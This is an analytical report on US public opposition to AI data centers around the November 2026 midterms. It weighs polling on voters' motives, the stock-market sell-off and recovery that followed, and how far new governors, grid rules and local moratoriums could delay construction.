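The Annenberg surveys allow a better test because they included the same questions about data centers and AI in both the spring and the summer. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys. The share who expected AI's effect on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%, which was not a statistically significant change, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68%. These results suggest that growing worry about AI doesn't explain the rise in opposition to data centers.

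The comparison between users and nonusers also suggests that opposition to data centers is not mainly a judgment on AI. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64% of nonusers and 60% of heavy users.

Since 61% of adults oppose a local data center and only 39% expect AI to be bad for the country, at least 22% of adults must oppose the data center for some other reason. That is more than a third of all opponents, and among heavy users the share is more than half. The true numbers are probably higher, because some people who expect harm from AI will not oppose a data center, or will oppose it for other reasons.

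This doesn't rule out AI as a motive for the rest. Another 35% of adults expected AI to do as much harm as good, and many of them may fear for their jobs or their privacy. More people expected harm than benefit in 12 of the 13 areas the Annenberg researchers asked about, all except medical research. Worry about AI could also have been high for some time but only affected views of data centers once people learned that AI was the reason for building so many. Pew found that awareness rose over the same period, which makes this plausible.

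### Evidence that people are judging AI

The most direct evidence for Primack's suggestion comes from an experiment reported in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), which compared attitudes to data centers with attitudes to landfills, distribution warehouses and nuclear power plants. The researchers conclude that people evaluated the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but that people who considered a data center were "passing judgment on the AI industry at large." Warehouses also bring traffic and landfills also pollute, so if only such nuisances mattered, people should reason about all of these facilities in much the same way.

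Gallup's finding that data centers meet more opposition than nuclear plants also leaves it unclear whether people object to AI itself. Physical danger alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but residents could prefer a nuclear plant because it supplies electricity and employs many people, while a data center consumes electricity and employs few.

Only 8% of opponents live near a data center, according to Bove (2026) in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing*, so personal annoyance with an existing data center explains little of the opposition. The figure is weaker evidence that AI explains the rest, because people can object to a data center before it is built, and a large new customer on the grid can affect electricity prices many miles away.

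Activist Brendan Steinhauser, who signed the letter asking the president to vet AI models, argues that data centers represent voters' "fear" and "angst" that AI will replace them. He also mentions rising energy prices and "corruption" by technology oligarchs. Steinhauser heads the Alliance for Secure AI, which gives him a reason to read the vote as a demand for AI regulation. Mehlman's clients may similarly prefer to hear that the vote was about water.

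The ballot measures can't show whether voters oppose data centers or AI itself. A town can control what companies build on its land but not how they develop AI, so voters who feared AI and voters who feared a water shortage had only the same measures to support. Even the 25-megawatt caps fit both explanations, because the data centers that use the most power are the ones companies build for AI.

Public First calls the strength of the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment." People in other countries use AI too, so opposition this strong probably takes more than worry about the technology. It also seems to require a construction boom, and perhaps a president who campaigns for it.

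### The affordability argument

Some Democrats and environmental groups think the opposition to data centers is really about the cost of living. Lori Lodes, president of the advocacy group Climate Power, told reporters after the midterms that data centers "really defined affordability for folks." The Associated Press also found that skepticism of data centers often blended with the campaign debate over prices. In the Reuters and Ipsos poll, 77% of people were worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares among Republicans, Democrats and independents.

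Yet people seldom give cost as their main reason. Only 10% of those in the Talking Points Memo survey singled out utility bills. Gallup found that 73% of people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy opposed a local data center, but so did 65% of those who didn't. The gap was much wider for environmental quality, with 78% of those who worried about it opposed, compared with 52% of those who didn't. Affordability probably explains why candidates of both parties could campaign against data centers better than it explains why so many people dislike them.

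The Washington Post's editorial board offered a related interpretation, quoted in The Week, that voters were "demanding better terms" and had not rejected data centers as such. This fits the many measures that set a threshold or require public approval. The Times and Siena poll also offers some support, since 56% of likely voters favored limits on AI data centers and 38% favored a total ban on building more. Someone who objects to AI itself has little reason to prefer a smaller data center or one that pays for its own power. Many people who want limits might accept the kind of bargain President Trump recommended after the election.

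## Did investors underestimate the opposition?

Investors probably underestimated how much opponents of data centers would win on November 3, especially in Texas. But they had ample warning that the opposition was large, and it is too early to know whether they misjudged how much it can slow construction. Share prices are only limited evidence for Trump Jr.'s claim. AI shares plunged two days after the vote, but the main indexes were back above their pre-election levels within a week of the plunge, and they later fell again mostly for other reasons.

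### What investors could have misjudged

Investors could have been wrong about how many people object to data centers, whether those people would win elections, or how much the winners could slow construction. They could have known the polls but assumed that few people would vote on the issue, or predicted the election results but thought them harmless because new governors would settle for concessions. Only slower construction would cost a data center company much money, so polls and elections matter to its investors mainly as signs of future delays.

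The risk of a delay lowers a company's value. Suppose a company builds a $1 billion data center with money that costs it 10% a year. If the site opens a year late, the company pays an extra $100 million in financing costs while the building earns nothing. If investors see a 10% chance of such a delay, the expected cost is $10 million. If they raise their estimate to 30% after an election, the expected cost rises to $30 million, and the company's market value should fall by about $20 million.

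If those investors had believed in the 30% chance all along, the share price would already reflect the $30 million, and the election would hardly move it. Investors call such a risk "priced in." A fall after an election therefore suggests that the result, or its likely consequences, surprised investors.

But investors can be surprised without having made a mistake. An investor who gave an outcome a 10% chance may have judged the evidence well, even if that outcome then happened. Whether investors underestimated the opposition, in the sense of making a mistake they could have avoided, depends on what they could have known before the vote.

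### The warnings before November 3

Polls had shown the size of the opposition for months, and local disputes had been delaying projects for even longer. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, reported in 2025 that opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects by March of that year, and another $98 billion in the next three months. These totals include projects that were only delayed, so they overstate what the industry lost permanently.

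Towns and states then began to act much more often. Asianet Newsable's *The AI Buildout Has A New Problem, And It’s Not Nvidia* reports that the data firm Wood Mackenzie counted more than 400 state and local moratorium actions after January 2026, compared with 45 in the previous three years, or about 30 times as many per month.

Companies had also warned their shareholders. In a securities filing in October 2025, Microsoft listed community opposition and local moratoriums among its risks. Such filings are weak warnings because companies list many possible problems, usually without saying how likely each one is.

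By the fall of 2026, people with money at stake could see the political danger. In October one Republican donor told Politico, "While AI may not kill us all, it might kill vulnerable Republicans this year," a remark repeated in The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue*. Another donor thought diesel prices and the war with Iran were hurting the party more. Ilan Benhamou of JPMorgan's equity sales desk told clients before the vote that the Texas governor's race was "the only thing that matters," according to The Korea Times' *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates power of data-center opponents*.

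Texas is also where investors had the best excuse for being surprised. Republicans had held the governor's office for three decades, and Greg Abbott had himself turned against data centers, but he lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned partly on a moratorium. An investor could have expected Democrats to do well nationally without expecting Abbott to lose. In Georgia, another large data center market, Keisha Lance Bottoms ended more than 20 years of Republican governors.

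Meanwhile, the industry kept building. The largest technology companies planned to spend more than $740 billion in 2026, up from roughly $400 billion the year before, according to CNA's *Democrats' midterm sweep fuels $750 billion Big Tech rally*. Data center capacity under construction in the United States grew by nearly 50% in the first half of the year.

The heavy spending could mean either that the companies and their investors ignored the opposition or that the companies took it seriously, since a developer that expects a moratorium has a good reason to get its permits and break ground early. There were also reasons not to worry. Of 16 states that considered a statewide moratorium, only one passed a bill through its legislature. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, described the opposition after the election as "more bark than bite, so far," Asianet Newsable reported.

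By November, any investor paying attention would have heard of the opposition. Investors could still reasonably expect it to delay few projects, at least until the results of the governors' races came in.

### November 4 and 5

The broad market rallied on Wednesday, November 4, the day after the election. The S&P 500 rose 1.6% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite rose 1.4%. The Dow Jones Industrial Average gained 3%, its best post-midterm performance in 44 years, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). Oil prices fell more than 8%, and investors seemed to hope that a divided government would make policy steadier.

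The companies that build and run data centers had a much worse day. Before the market opened, several were down less than 3%, and Nebius was up nearly 2%. The losses grew during the session, with Cipher Digital falling 14.3% and Applied Digital 4.1%, according to CNA's *AI data-center stocks slide, renewables rally after Democratic US midterm sweep*. Investors therefore took some hours to decide that the election results were bad for these companies, even though the main results were already known.

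Some losses that day were unrelated to data centers. SpaceX, which was 1789 Capital's largest holding in June, fell 4.6%. One analyst pointed to Musk's donations to Republicans and the closer scrutiny his companies could face from a Democratic Congress.

On Thursday, November 5, the selling spread to nearly everything connected with AI. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% and the S&P 500 4.4%, their worst losses since April 2025. The Philadelphia semiconductor index fell 12%, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet each lost 2.2%.

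Part of any company's loss on such a day comes from the fall of the whole market. Subtracting the S&P 500's return gives a rough idea of the rest. For the semiconductor index, that is −12 − (−4.4) = −7.6 percentage points. For Amazon it is −2.2 − (−4.4) = +2.2 points, so its shareholders lost money but did better than the market. The table shows the same calculation for other companies. The November 5 figures come from The Straits Times and Stanciuc (2026), *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Most of the November 4 figures are approximate because they come from CNA and Mint's *Will tighter AI regulation slow Big Tech spending?*, which reported prices during the trading day.

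| Company or index | Business | November 4 | November 5 | November 5, compared with the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor index | Chips | Not reported | −12% | −7.6 points |
| AMD | Chips | −1.5% | −17.3% | −12.9 points |
| Nvidia | Chips | −2.5% | −9.3% | −4.9 points |
| Nebius | Neocloud | Not reported | −15% | −10.6 points |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | −5.3% to −11% | −9.8% | −5.4 points |
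| GE Vernova | Power equipment | −5.8% | −7.4% | −3.0 points |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | +6% | −3.6% | +0.8 points |
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler | +5.7% | −2.2% | +2.2 points |
| Amazon | Hyperscaler | +7.4% to +8% | −2.2% | +2.2 points |

The adjustment is crude. Chip shares usually swing more than the market does. If they typically move one and a half times as much, for example, a 4.4% market fall would account for a 6.6% fall in chip shares, leaving only 5.4 percentage points of their loss to explain. The 4.4% also already includes a good part of the AI sell-off, because AI companies make up so much of the S&P 500.

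Over the two days from the election to Thursday's close, Amazon gained about 5%, while the S&P 500 lost 2.8% and CoreWeave lost between 15% and 20%.

### Why companies that borrow lost more

CoreWeave and Nebius are neoclouds, smaller companies that borrow heavily to build data centers and rent out the computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are hyperscalers, which can pay for much of their construction with income from their other businesses. A delay hurts both, but neoclouds have much less other income to help them through it.

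In the example of the $1 billion site, a one-year delay costs $100 million in financing. A hyperscaler can cover that from its advertising or cloud profits, but a neocloud may have been counting on rent from that building to pay its lenders. If the building is late, the neocloud has to borrow more to pay the interest, and lenders who see it struggling will charge more for the new loan. CNA reported that several of the smaller companies were spending several times their revenue to meet a growing backlog of orders.

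The price of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's failure to repay, shows how worried lenders had become. On November 5, five-year protection on CoreWeave's debt reached a record 1,267.9 basis points, or about $1.27 million a year to insure $10 million of debt. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that price corresponds to about a 21% chance of default each year. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also want to be paid for taking the risk.

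A slowdown could even help the hyperscalers. Art Hogan, chief market strategist at B. Riley Wealth, argued on November 4 that their existing data centers would become more valuable if nobody could build too many new ones. The hyperscalers would also spend less, which investors anxious about their spending had reason to welcome. The companies' latest quarterly results had shown that AI was turning cash-rich companies into borrowers. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, said building at "a more measured pace" was "likely a good thing in the eyes of many investors."

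Whether Trump Jr. was right therefore depends partly on which investors he meant. Anyone who owned CoreWeave and ignored the opposition lost money on both days. Amazon's shareholders would have been better off ignoring it, at least through Thursday.

### How much value did investors lose?

Estimates of the November 5 losses in news reports range from $1 trillion to $3 trillion because they cover different companies at different times of day.

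| Loss | What it covers | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $1 trillion | The "Magnificent Seven" technology companies | After the close | Mollman |
| More than $2 trillion | The Nasdaq 100 | During the day | Nishant and Valetkevitch |
| $2.3 trillion | The Nasdaq 100 | After the close | Stanciuc |
| $2.5 trillion | The Nasdaq 100 | After the close | The Straits Times |
| About $3 trillion | All American shares | During the day | Gioino |

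The smallest figure comes from Mollman (2026), *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*. The Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) are all in the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange. The companies in that index are also part of the wider American market. The totals therefore overlap, and adding them together would count some companies more than once.

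Reuters journalists Nishant and Valetkevitch wrote when the Nasdaq 100 was down 5.9%. It closed down 6.4%, so their dollar figure is lower than the later ones. The two closing figures are harder to explain because both sources give the same percentage. If a 6.4% fall cost $2.5 trillion, the companies had been worth about $39 trillion, while a loss of $2.3 trillion implies about $36 trillion. The sources probably counted the companies' shares differently.

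All of these sums are much larger than the direct cost of delays. If opponents delayed all of the technology giants' planned spending for 2026 by a year, that would cost $74 billion at the 10% financing cost used above, or about 3% of $2.5 trillion. The true figure would be higher, because owners would also lose revenue and chipmakers would lose sales. But the gap is too wide for delays alone to explain. Either investors suddenly expected opponents to prevent a great deal of construction for good, or the election prompted investors to act on doubts they already had.

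### Other explanations for the fall

News reports generally blamed the sell-off on the election. AI shares fell worldwide as investors worried about possible moratoriums after the Democratic victories, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/5/2026* (2026). Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at JonesTrading, thought the governorships mattered most, because they made a slower buildout likely. These explanations are informed guesses, since nobody asks all the sellers why they sold.

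The delay is a problem for this account, because investors knew most of the results on Wednesday, when the Nasdaq rose. Between the two sessions, Asian markets fell heavily, with South Korea's main index down 5.28%, so American investors may have been reacting partly to those losses. But Vistra, a power company with plants in Texas, and Vertiv, which makes data center equipment, had already fallen 14% and 13% on Wednesday. The companies most obviously exposed to moratoriums therefore fell first and others followed, as one would expect if investors needed time to work out the consequences.

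Roughly two-thirds of the decline also came before any votes were counted in the election. The Nasdaq set its record on October 6 and was about 8% below it on November 3. On November 5 it closed 11.9% below the record, which put it in a correction.

Some of those earlier sellers may have been preparing for a Democratic victory, in which case the market had already priced in part of the risk. But people at the time mostly gave other explanations for the selling. On October 14, for example, the S&P 500 had its worst day since July after a government report showed inflation accelerating, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026).

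Investors were also worried about debt before the vote. Interest rates had climbed late in the summer, and investors had doubted since then that the neoclouds could keep raising money. CoreWeave and Nebius each lost at least half their value between October 6 and November 5. Given how much CoreWeave fell in the two days after the election, it must have been down by well over a third before the vote.

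Higher interest rates had made the neoclouds fragile, but something else set off the selling on November 5. The yield on 10-year Treasury bonds, a benchmark for long-term borrowing costs, fell that day from 4.90% to 4.84%, Stanciuc reported. A lower yield normally helps companies that borrow. The day's economic news was also fairly good, with fewer Americans filing for unemployment benefits.

Doubts about whether AI will earn back its costs had a similar effect. Mint reported that Alphabet's latest results showed more cash flowing out and slower growth in its search business than analysts had expected. Investors who already suspect that a data center won't pay for itself have little patience for delays in opening it.

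Poor earnings explain some of the falls in chip stocks. Qualcomm fell 11.2% and Arm 11% after disappointing results in the technology sector. But AMD fell further, by 17.3%, just after reporting a much better profit than analysts expected.

The sell-off also went beyond AI but fell short of a general panic. The Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies that includes none of the technology giants, fell 4.4%, as much as the S&P 500. But four of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose that day, including everyday consumer goods.

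This evidence suggests that the election set off the fall on November 5 but was not the only reason the fall was so large. Debt and doubts about returns had already weakened AI shares, and a smaller political shock might have been enough to start the selling.

### The recovery

The market began to recover on November 6, when the Nasdaq rose 1.09% and the S&P 500 rose 0.31%. By November 11 both indexes were slightly higher than before the election. The table gives their closing levels on selected days. The figures come from or are calculated from the Associated Press report on November 5 and others in the same series, which La Nación carried as *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/4/2026* (2026) and in its editions for November 11, November 18 and December 4.

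| Close | S&P 500 | Change since November 3 | Nasdaq Composite | Change since November 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 3, election day | 7,568.92 | | 25,372.01 | |
| November 4 | 7,688.62 | +1.6% | 25,736.51 | +1.4% |
| November 5 | 7,353.73 | −2.8% | 24,315.00 | −4.2% |
| November 11 | 7,619.38 | +0.7% | 25,466.19 | +0.4% |
| November 17, Trump Jr.'s interview | 7,340.53 | −3.0% | 24,328.38 | −4.1% |
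| December 4 | 7,297.07 | −3.6% | 24,186.78 | −4.7% |

CoreWeave, the neocloud that had come to represent the danger of borrowing to build, led the market's gains on November 11 after its summer results beat analysts' expectations. The market rose even though Hinojosa was still going to be governor of Texas and the local limits were still in force.

If Primack had asked his question that evening, Trump Jr. could have answered that the market had recovered from the election. By November 17 the S&P 500 was lower than after the sell-off, which made it more plausible that investors had underestimated the opposition. But the index had been falling since November 12, and the biggest news about AI shares over those days was a scandal at Nvidia.

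### Nvidia and Anthropic

Nvidia's troubles began before the election. On October 29 the New York Times reported that U.S. intelligence officials believed a businesswoman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was passing information to Beijing. Huang admitted on November 8 that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and he resigned on November 12, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns*. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14% that day before recovering half the loss. The S&P 500 initially slipped only 0.4%.

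The following week was much worse. Nvidia lost 23%, its worst week since October 2008, and reports that regulators were examining its accounts added to the selling, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure and Stock Surge*. The same article links Friday's sell-off to fears that the AI boom was ending, "especially as Democrats are set to take control of the next Congress." The election still worried investors, but it was now one of several concerns.

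Then Nvidia's board brought Huang back on Monday, November 23. The company's shares rose 31%, the Nasdaq 6.5% and the S&P 500 4.7%, and CoreWeave and Nebius also surged, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Shares Skyrocket 31% After Trump Takes Credit*. The Nasdaq 100 gained more than $2 trillion in a day, close to what it had lost in the post-election sell-off on November 5, although Huang's return did not make data center permits any easier to get.

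Anthropic's share listing on November 19 is in some ways a better guide to what investors thought of the opposition, because it required them to put new money into an AI company two weeks after the vote. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sold its shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. It has nearly $900 billion in commitments to buy computing power, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). To get that computing power, it needs other companies to finish many data centers on time.

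Investors ordered about six times as many Anthropic shares as were available in the IPO, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported that the shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price, on a day when the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both lost more than 2%. People who bought at that price are very unlikely to have thought that voters were about to stop the AI industry from growing.

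The investors did not necessarily think the opposition was harmless, however. Anthropic launched its sales campaign after the election, so the planned range may already have reflected the results. One analyst suggested that some buyers may have wanted any stake they could get in a leading AI company. The listing also did not lift other AI shares. In ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), the Associated Press blamed that day's losses on worries that the AI boom might be over.

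By early December investors had more reasons to sell. On December 4 the S&P 500 lost 1.5% and the Nasdaq 2.4%, leaving both slightly below their November 5 closes. Nvidia fell 7.81% after a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Senators had questioned Huang the day before about the suspected diversion of its chips. OpenAI's annualized revenue had barely grown in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's own target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centers, fell to its lowest share price in more than three years.

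Russ Mould, investment director at the broker AJ Bell, said the fear was that "enormous levels of spending are not in line with the returns," according to RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026). Interest rates had also become a bigger burden. The 10-year Treasury yield was 5.02%, higher than before the election, and traders saw about a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week. Neither report mentions moratoriums as a cause of the day's losses.

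### What a recovery or a lasting fall would mean

The recovery by November 11 suggests that many who sold on November 5 overreacted, or that good news such as CoreWeave's results made up for the political risk. It does not show that investors had judged the opposition correctly. If the election lowered a company's value by 5% and better earnings raised it by 5%, the share price would end up about where it started, but the opposition would still have cost shareholders money.

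The lower prices of early December are no better as evidence for Trump Jr.'s claim. A lasting fall would support it only if the losses were concentrated in companies that still need permits, such as CoreWeave and Applied Digital, rather than in those that already own plenty of data centers. That was the pattern on November 4, but a month later the market was reacting to Nvidia's accounts and OpenAI's sales, which would have hurt AI shares even if every ballot measure had failed.

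Some economists think slower construction would be good for investors in the long run. The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense* argues that AI companies' spending plans far exceed any revenue they can plausibly expect, and that a pause could let revenue catch up before the bubble bursts. On that view, overestimating AI's profits was a worse mistake than underestimating the opposition. The opposition might even spare investors some of the consequences, though a neocloud with loans to repay might not survive the pause.

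The best support for Trump Jr.'s claim comes from how investors reacted. They treated the result in Texas as a wake-up call, The Korea Times reported. Data center shares barely moved before the market opened on November 4, but lost far more once trading began. Investors seem to have known that people disliked data centers, but not to have expected that dislike to help unseat the governor of Texas. It will take longer to find out whether they also underestimated the effect on construction. Aliaga thinks projects planned for 2028 and later are the most exposed, and many of those do not have permits yet.

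## How much construction can the opponents stop?

Opponents of data centers will probably delay much more construction than they prevent. The most detailed forecast since the election, Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), estimates that a new pause in Texas would delay about 3 gigawatts (GW) of data centers, compared with the 121 GW that Rystad expects companies to build nationwide from 2027 to 2030. Larger figures in the news, such as Goldman Sachs's 45% of planned capacity, count everything planned in states where officials might act.

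### The winners and their promises

Gina Hinojosa's promise matters most to the industry because Texas has about a quarter of the country's planned capacity. She pledged an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes "real protections" for Texans, as Bickerton reported in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026). She wants developers to hire union labor, stop using nondisclosure agreements, protect local water and pay for the electrical equipment they need. After the election she told CNN that she didn't hate data centers, only the way they took advantage of Texas.

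In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms promised an executive order to pause construction while the state studies the effects on electric bills, communities and the environment. Amy Acton of Ohio supported a moratorium that would still allow a new data center if the developer covered all utility costs, used union labor and met environmental standards, according to UA.News' *US governors-elect promise to limit data centers*. David Crowley of Wisconsin at first opposed any moratorium but later supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent. He also promised to abolish the state's sales tax exemption for data centers.

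Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor favored stronger regulation or restrictions, and that 12 supported bans or moratoriums, ABC News reported. So about 20 of the winners want tighter rules without a halt. The difference is large for developers, who can meet tighter rules by spending money but can only wait for a moratorium to end.

### Who can stop a data center

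A large data center needs suitably zoned land, environmental permits and a great deal of electricity, and no single official controls all of these.

A governor can act fastest by ordering state agencies to stop issuing permits. Kathy Hochul of New York did so in July with the country's first statewide moratorium on very large data centers. Her one-year order suspends state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state*. Such an order affects only what state agencies control, and a court can overturn it if the governor lacked the authority. Bottoms has promised to pause construction, which may be harder to defend than withholding new permits. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that it was unclear whether her pause would survive a legal challenge.

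Utilities and grid operators connect data centers to the grid, mostly under rules that state commissions set. Governors appoint the commissioners in many states, but Georgia's voters elect theirs and have just given Democrats a majority. States have often used these rules to make connecting more expensive. Virginia will require data centers that sign contracts from January to commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. A hyperscaler can afford that, but a developer with no customers yet may not.

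Some developers avoid the wait for the grid by installing gas turbines, which need air permits from a state's environmental agency. These permits have sometimes received little scrutiny. Wired found that at least 38 Texas data centers had obtained "minor" air permits since 2024 without public notice, according to the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily. A governor who can persuade the agency to stop issuing them can delay these projects even if they never connect to the grid. Data centers that make up about half of Texas's planned capacity would generate some or all of their own power.

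State legislatures generally decide on tax exemptions, but agencies often approve individual applications. Arizona suspended its exemption for three years, but its commerce authority approved 107 applications before the suspension began, as Boan reported in *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*. In Georgia, Republicans blocked attempts two years in a row to pause the tax breaks. Even a repeal only makes data centers more expensive, so it is most likely to stop projects that were barely profitable.

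Towns and counties control zoning, but their power to ban data centers outright is weaker than the November ballot measures might suggest. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) warns that courts would almost certainly reject a permanent ban because it would exclude a lawful use of land. A moratorium is easier to defend if the local government had the authority to adopt it, followed the proper procedure and is using the time to write rules. But state laws differ and courts have decided few cases about data centers, so the bans in Ohio may fare better than that warning implies.

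Arizona towns that restrict data centers may also have to compensate landowners, *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown* reports. Proposition 207, which voters approved in 2006, requires compensation when a government reduces the value of land by restricting its use. After Phoenix regulated data centers in 2025, landowners asked for $750 million, or about 10% of the city's operating budget. Phoenix gave four of them permission to build.

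Permanent statewide rules usually require a law. In 2026 Tennessee barred utilities from making households pay the cost of connecting data centers, and Oklahoma and New Jersey created separate terms for very large customers, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). None of the three stops construction. They are closer than a moratorium to what most of the new governors have promised.

### Projects that already have approval

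Many new limits don't apply to projects that are far enough along. A legal principle called vested rights often lets a developer with a valid approval finish a project under the old rules. Some states protect developers once they file a complete application, while others require them to have started building or spent substantial money.

Suppose a county approves a 500-megawatt data center in May, the developer pours the foundations in August, and voters adopt a 25-megawatt cap in November. In most states the developer could probably finish the project. A competitor who had only bought land next door would have to obey the cap.

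Vested zoning protects a developer's right to put up a building but doesn't guarantee electricity, so the developer may still have to wait for a grid connection or an air permit.

Hinojosa said on Fox News on November 19 that she did not think she could stop projects that already had approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. That limit would exempt most of the data centers that companies will finish soon. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) estimated in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the 20 largest state markets was already under construction. They expected another 62.2 GW nationwide in 2028, most of it not yet under construction.

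### Texas

Greg Abbott, the outgoing governor, imposed two pauses before he lost the election. On August 3 he ordered an audit of data centers seeking grid connections, and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for those of 75 megawatts or more. On September 21 he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT finished its review.

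The permit pause was brief and, at first, only partial. In October advocacy groups noticed that the commission was still approving some construction permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The commission then suspended those permits and shut down its electronic filing system. On November 13, ten days after the election, Abbott's office told the commission that ERCOT had gathered the information it needed on community impacts. The commission was issuing permits again by November 16, although ERCOT's full findings were not due until December 10.

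The grid pause has lasted longer. As of November 28, there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed approving connections, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* gives the impression that both pauses ended, but its figure of 1,800 is roughly the number of requests in ERCOT's queue. State utility commissioners will discuss the audit on December 17.

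The queue is also a poor guide to how much companies will build. It contained 474 GW of requests in August, about five times the most electricity Texas has ever used at once. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it put only 66.4 GW in its top tier.

Developers have until January 19, when Hinojosa takes office, to obtain permits. Some can apply early for the stormwater permits they need to clear land. Air permits generally take longer than two months, so a new pause would affect most projects that plan to run their own turbines. A $24 billion data center planned by SpaceX, one of 1789 Capital's holdings, received its air permit after Abbott's pause ended, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. According to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*, the investment bank TD Cowen thinks Abbott's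 late approvals will make Hinojosa's supporters demand a firmer stand.

As governor, Hinojosa will name the chairs of the environmental and utility commissions. But the commissioners serve fixed terms, so at first she will have to work with Abbott's appointees. She also needs the legislature for permanent rules. Democrats will control the state House, but Republicans still hold the Senate, and the regular session runs only from January 12 to May 31.

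Republican senators want new rules as well. Charles Perry introduced a bill on November 12 that covers cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax breaks. It would take effect on September 1, 2027. Its 15 joint authors already give it majority support in the Senate, so the disagreement will probably be about how strict the rules should be.

The Senate can block a permanent ban, but it can't end a moratorium by refusing to negotiate, because Hinojosa has promised to keep hers until a law passes. That gives the industry's allies a reason to compromise. Hinojosa also has reasons to compromise, since a long pause would invite lawsuits and could drive investment to other states.

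### Estimates of what is at risk

Estimates of how much construction the opponents could affect range from about 3 GW to more than 150 GW. Reuters' *Companies most exposed to potential US data-center curbs after blue sweep* reported the table's figures from the banks Goldman Sachs and UBS.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Planned capacity in states where Democrats could restrict data centers | About 45% of the US total, including 25% in Texas |
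| Fat Tail Daily | Planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause | 158 GW, or about 40% of the US total |
| UBS | Capacity due in 2028 that pauses could affect | About 30% of that year's additions |
| Barkin and colleagues | Capacity planned for 2028 in states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause, if all of them won | About 30 GW |
| Rystad Energy | Capacity that a new Texas pause would delay by at least three months | About 3 GW |

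Most of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. If 158 GW is 40% of planned capacity, companies plan to build about 395 GW in total. Many of those projects will not be built even if nobody objects.

Rystad Energy expects companies to build 121 GW from 2027 through 2030, out of the 300 GW they have announced for those years. By its figures, only 16% of the expected capacity, or about 19 GW, still needs approval. Much of that is outside Texas or can wait for a permit without opening late, so a new Texas pause would delay about 3 GW.

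Texas may account for most of UBS's figure. According to Fat Tail Daily, the bank separately estimated that 18 GW of the state's capacity planned for 2028 was at risk. If UBS expects about as much construction that year as Barkin and colleagues do, 18 GW is 29% of the national total. UBS made both estimates before Texas resumed issuing permits, so they may now be too high.

None of the five figures is a forecast of cancellations. Goldman Sachs and Fat Tail Daily measure where the plans are, and Goldman expects any halts to be short. UBS expects a slower buildout. Rystad Energy assumes companies will still build the delayed projects, most of them by the end of 2030.

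The 3 GW figure depends heavily on how long Texas waits. It assumes that a pause begins on January 19, that new rules take effect in September 2027, and that agencies start issuing approvals about two months later. If the agencies took six to eight months, the delayed capacity would grow to about 7 GW. If the pauses continued for another year, it would exceed 10 GW, and the country would have about 170 GW of data centers at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, or 4% less. Without a new Texas pause, only about 1 GW nationwide would be late. For comparison, Rystad Energy expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

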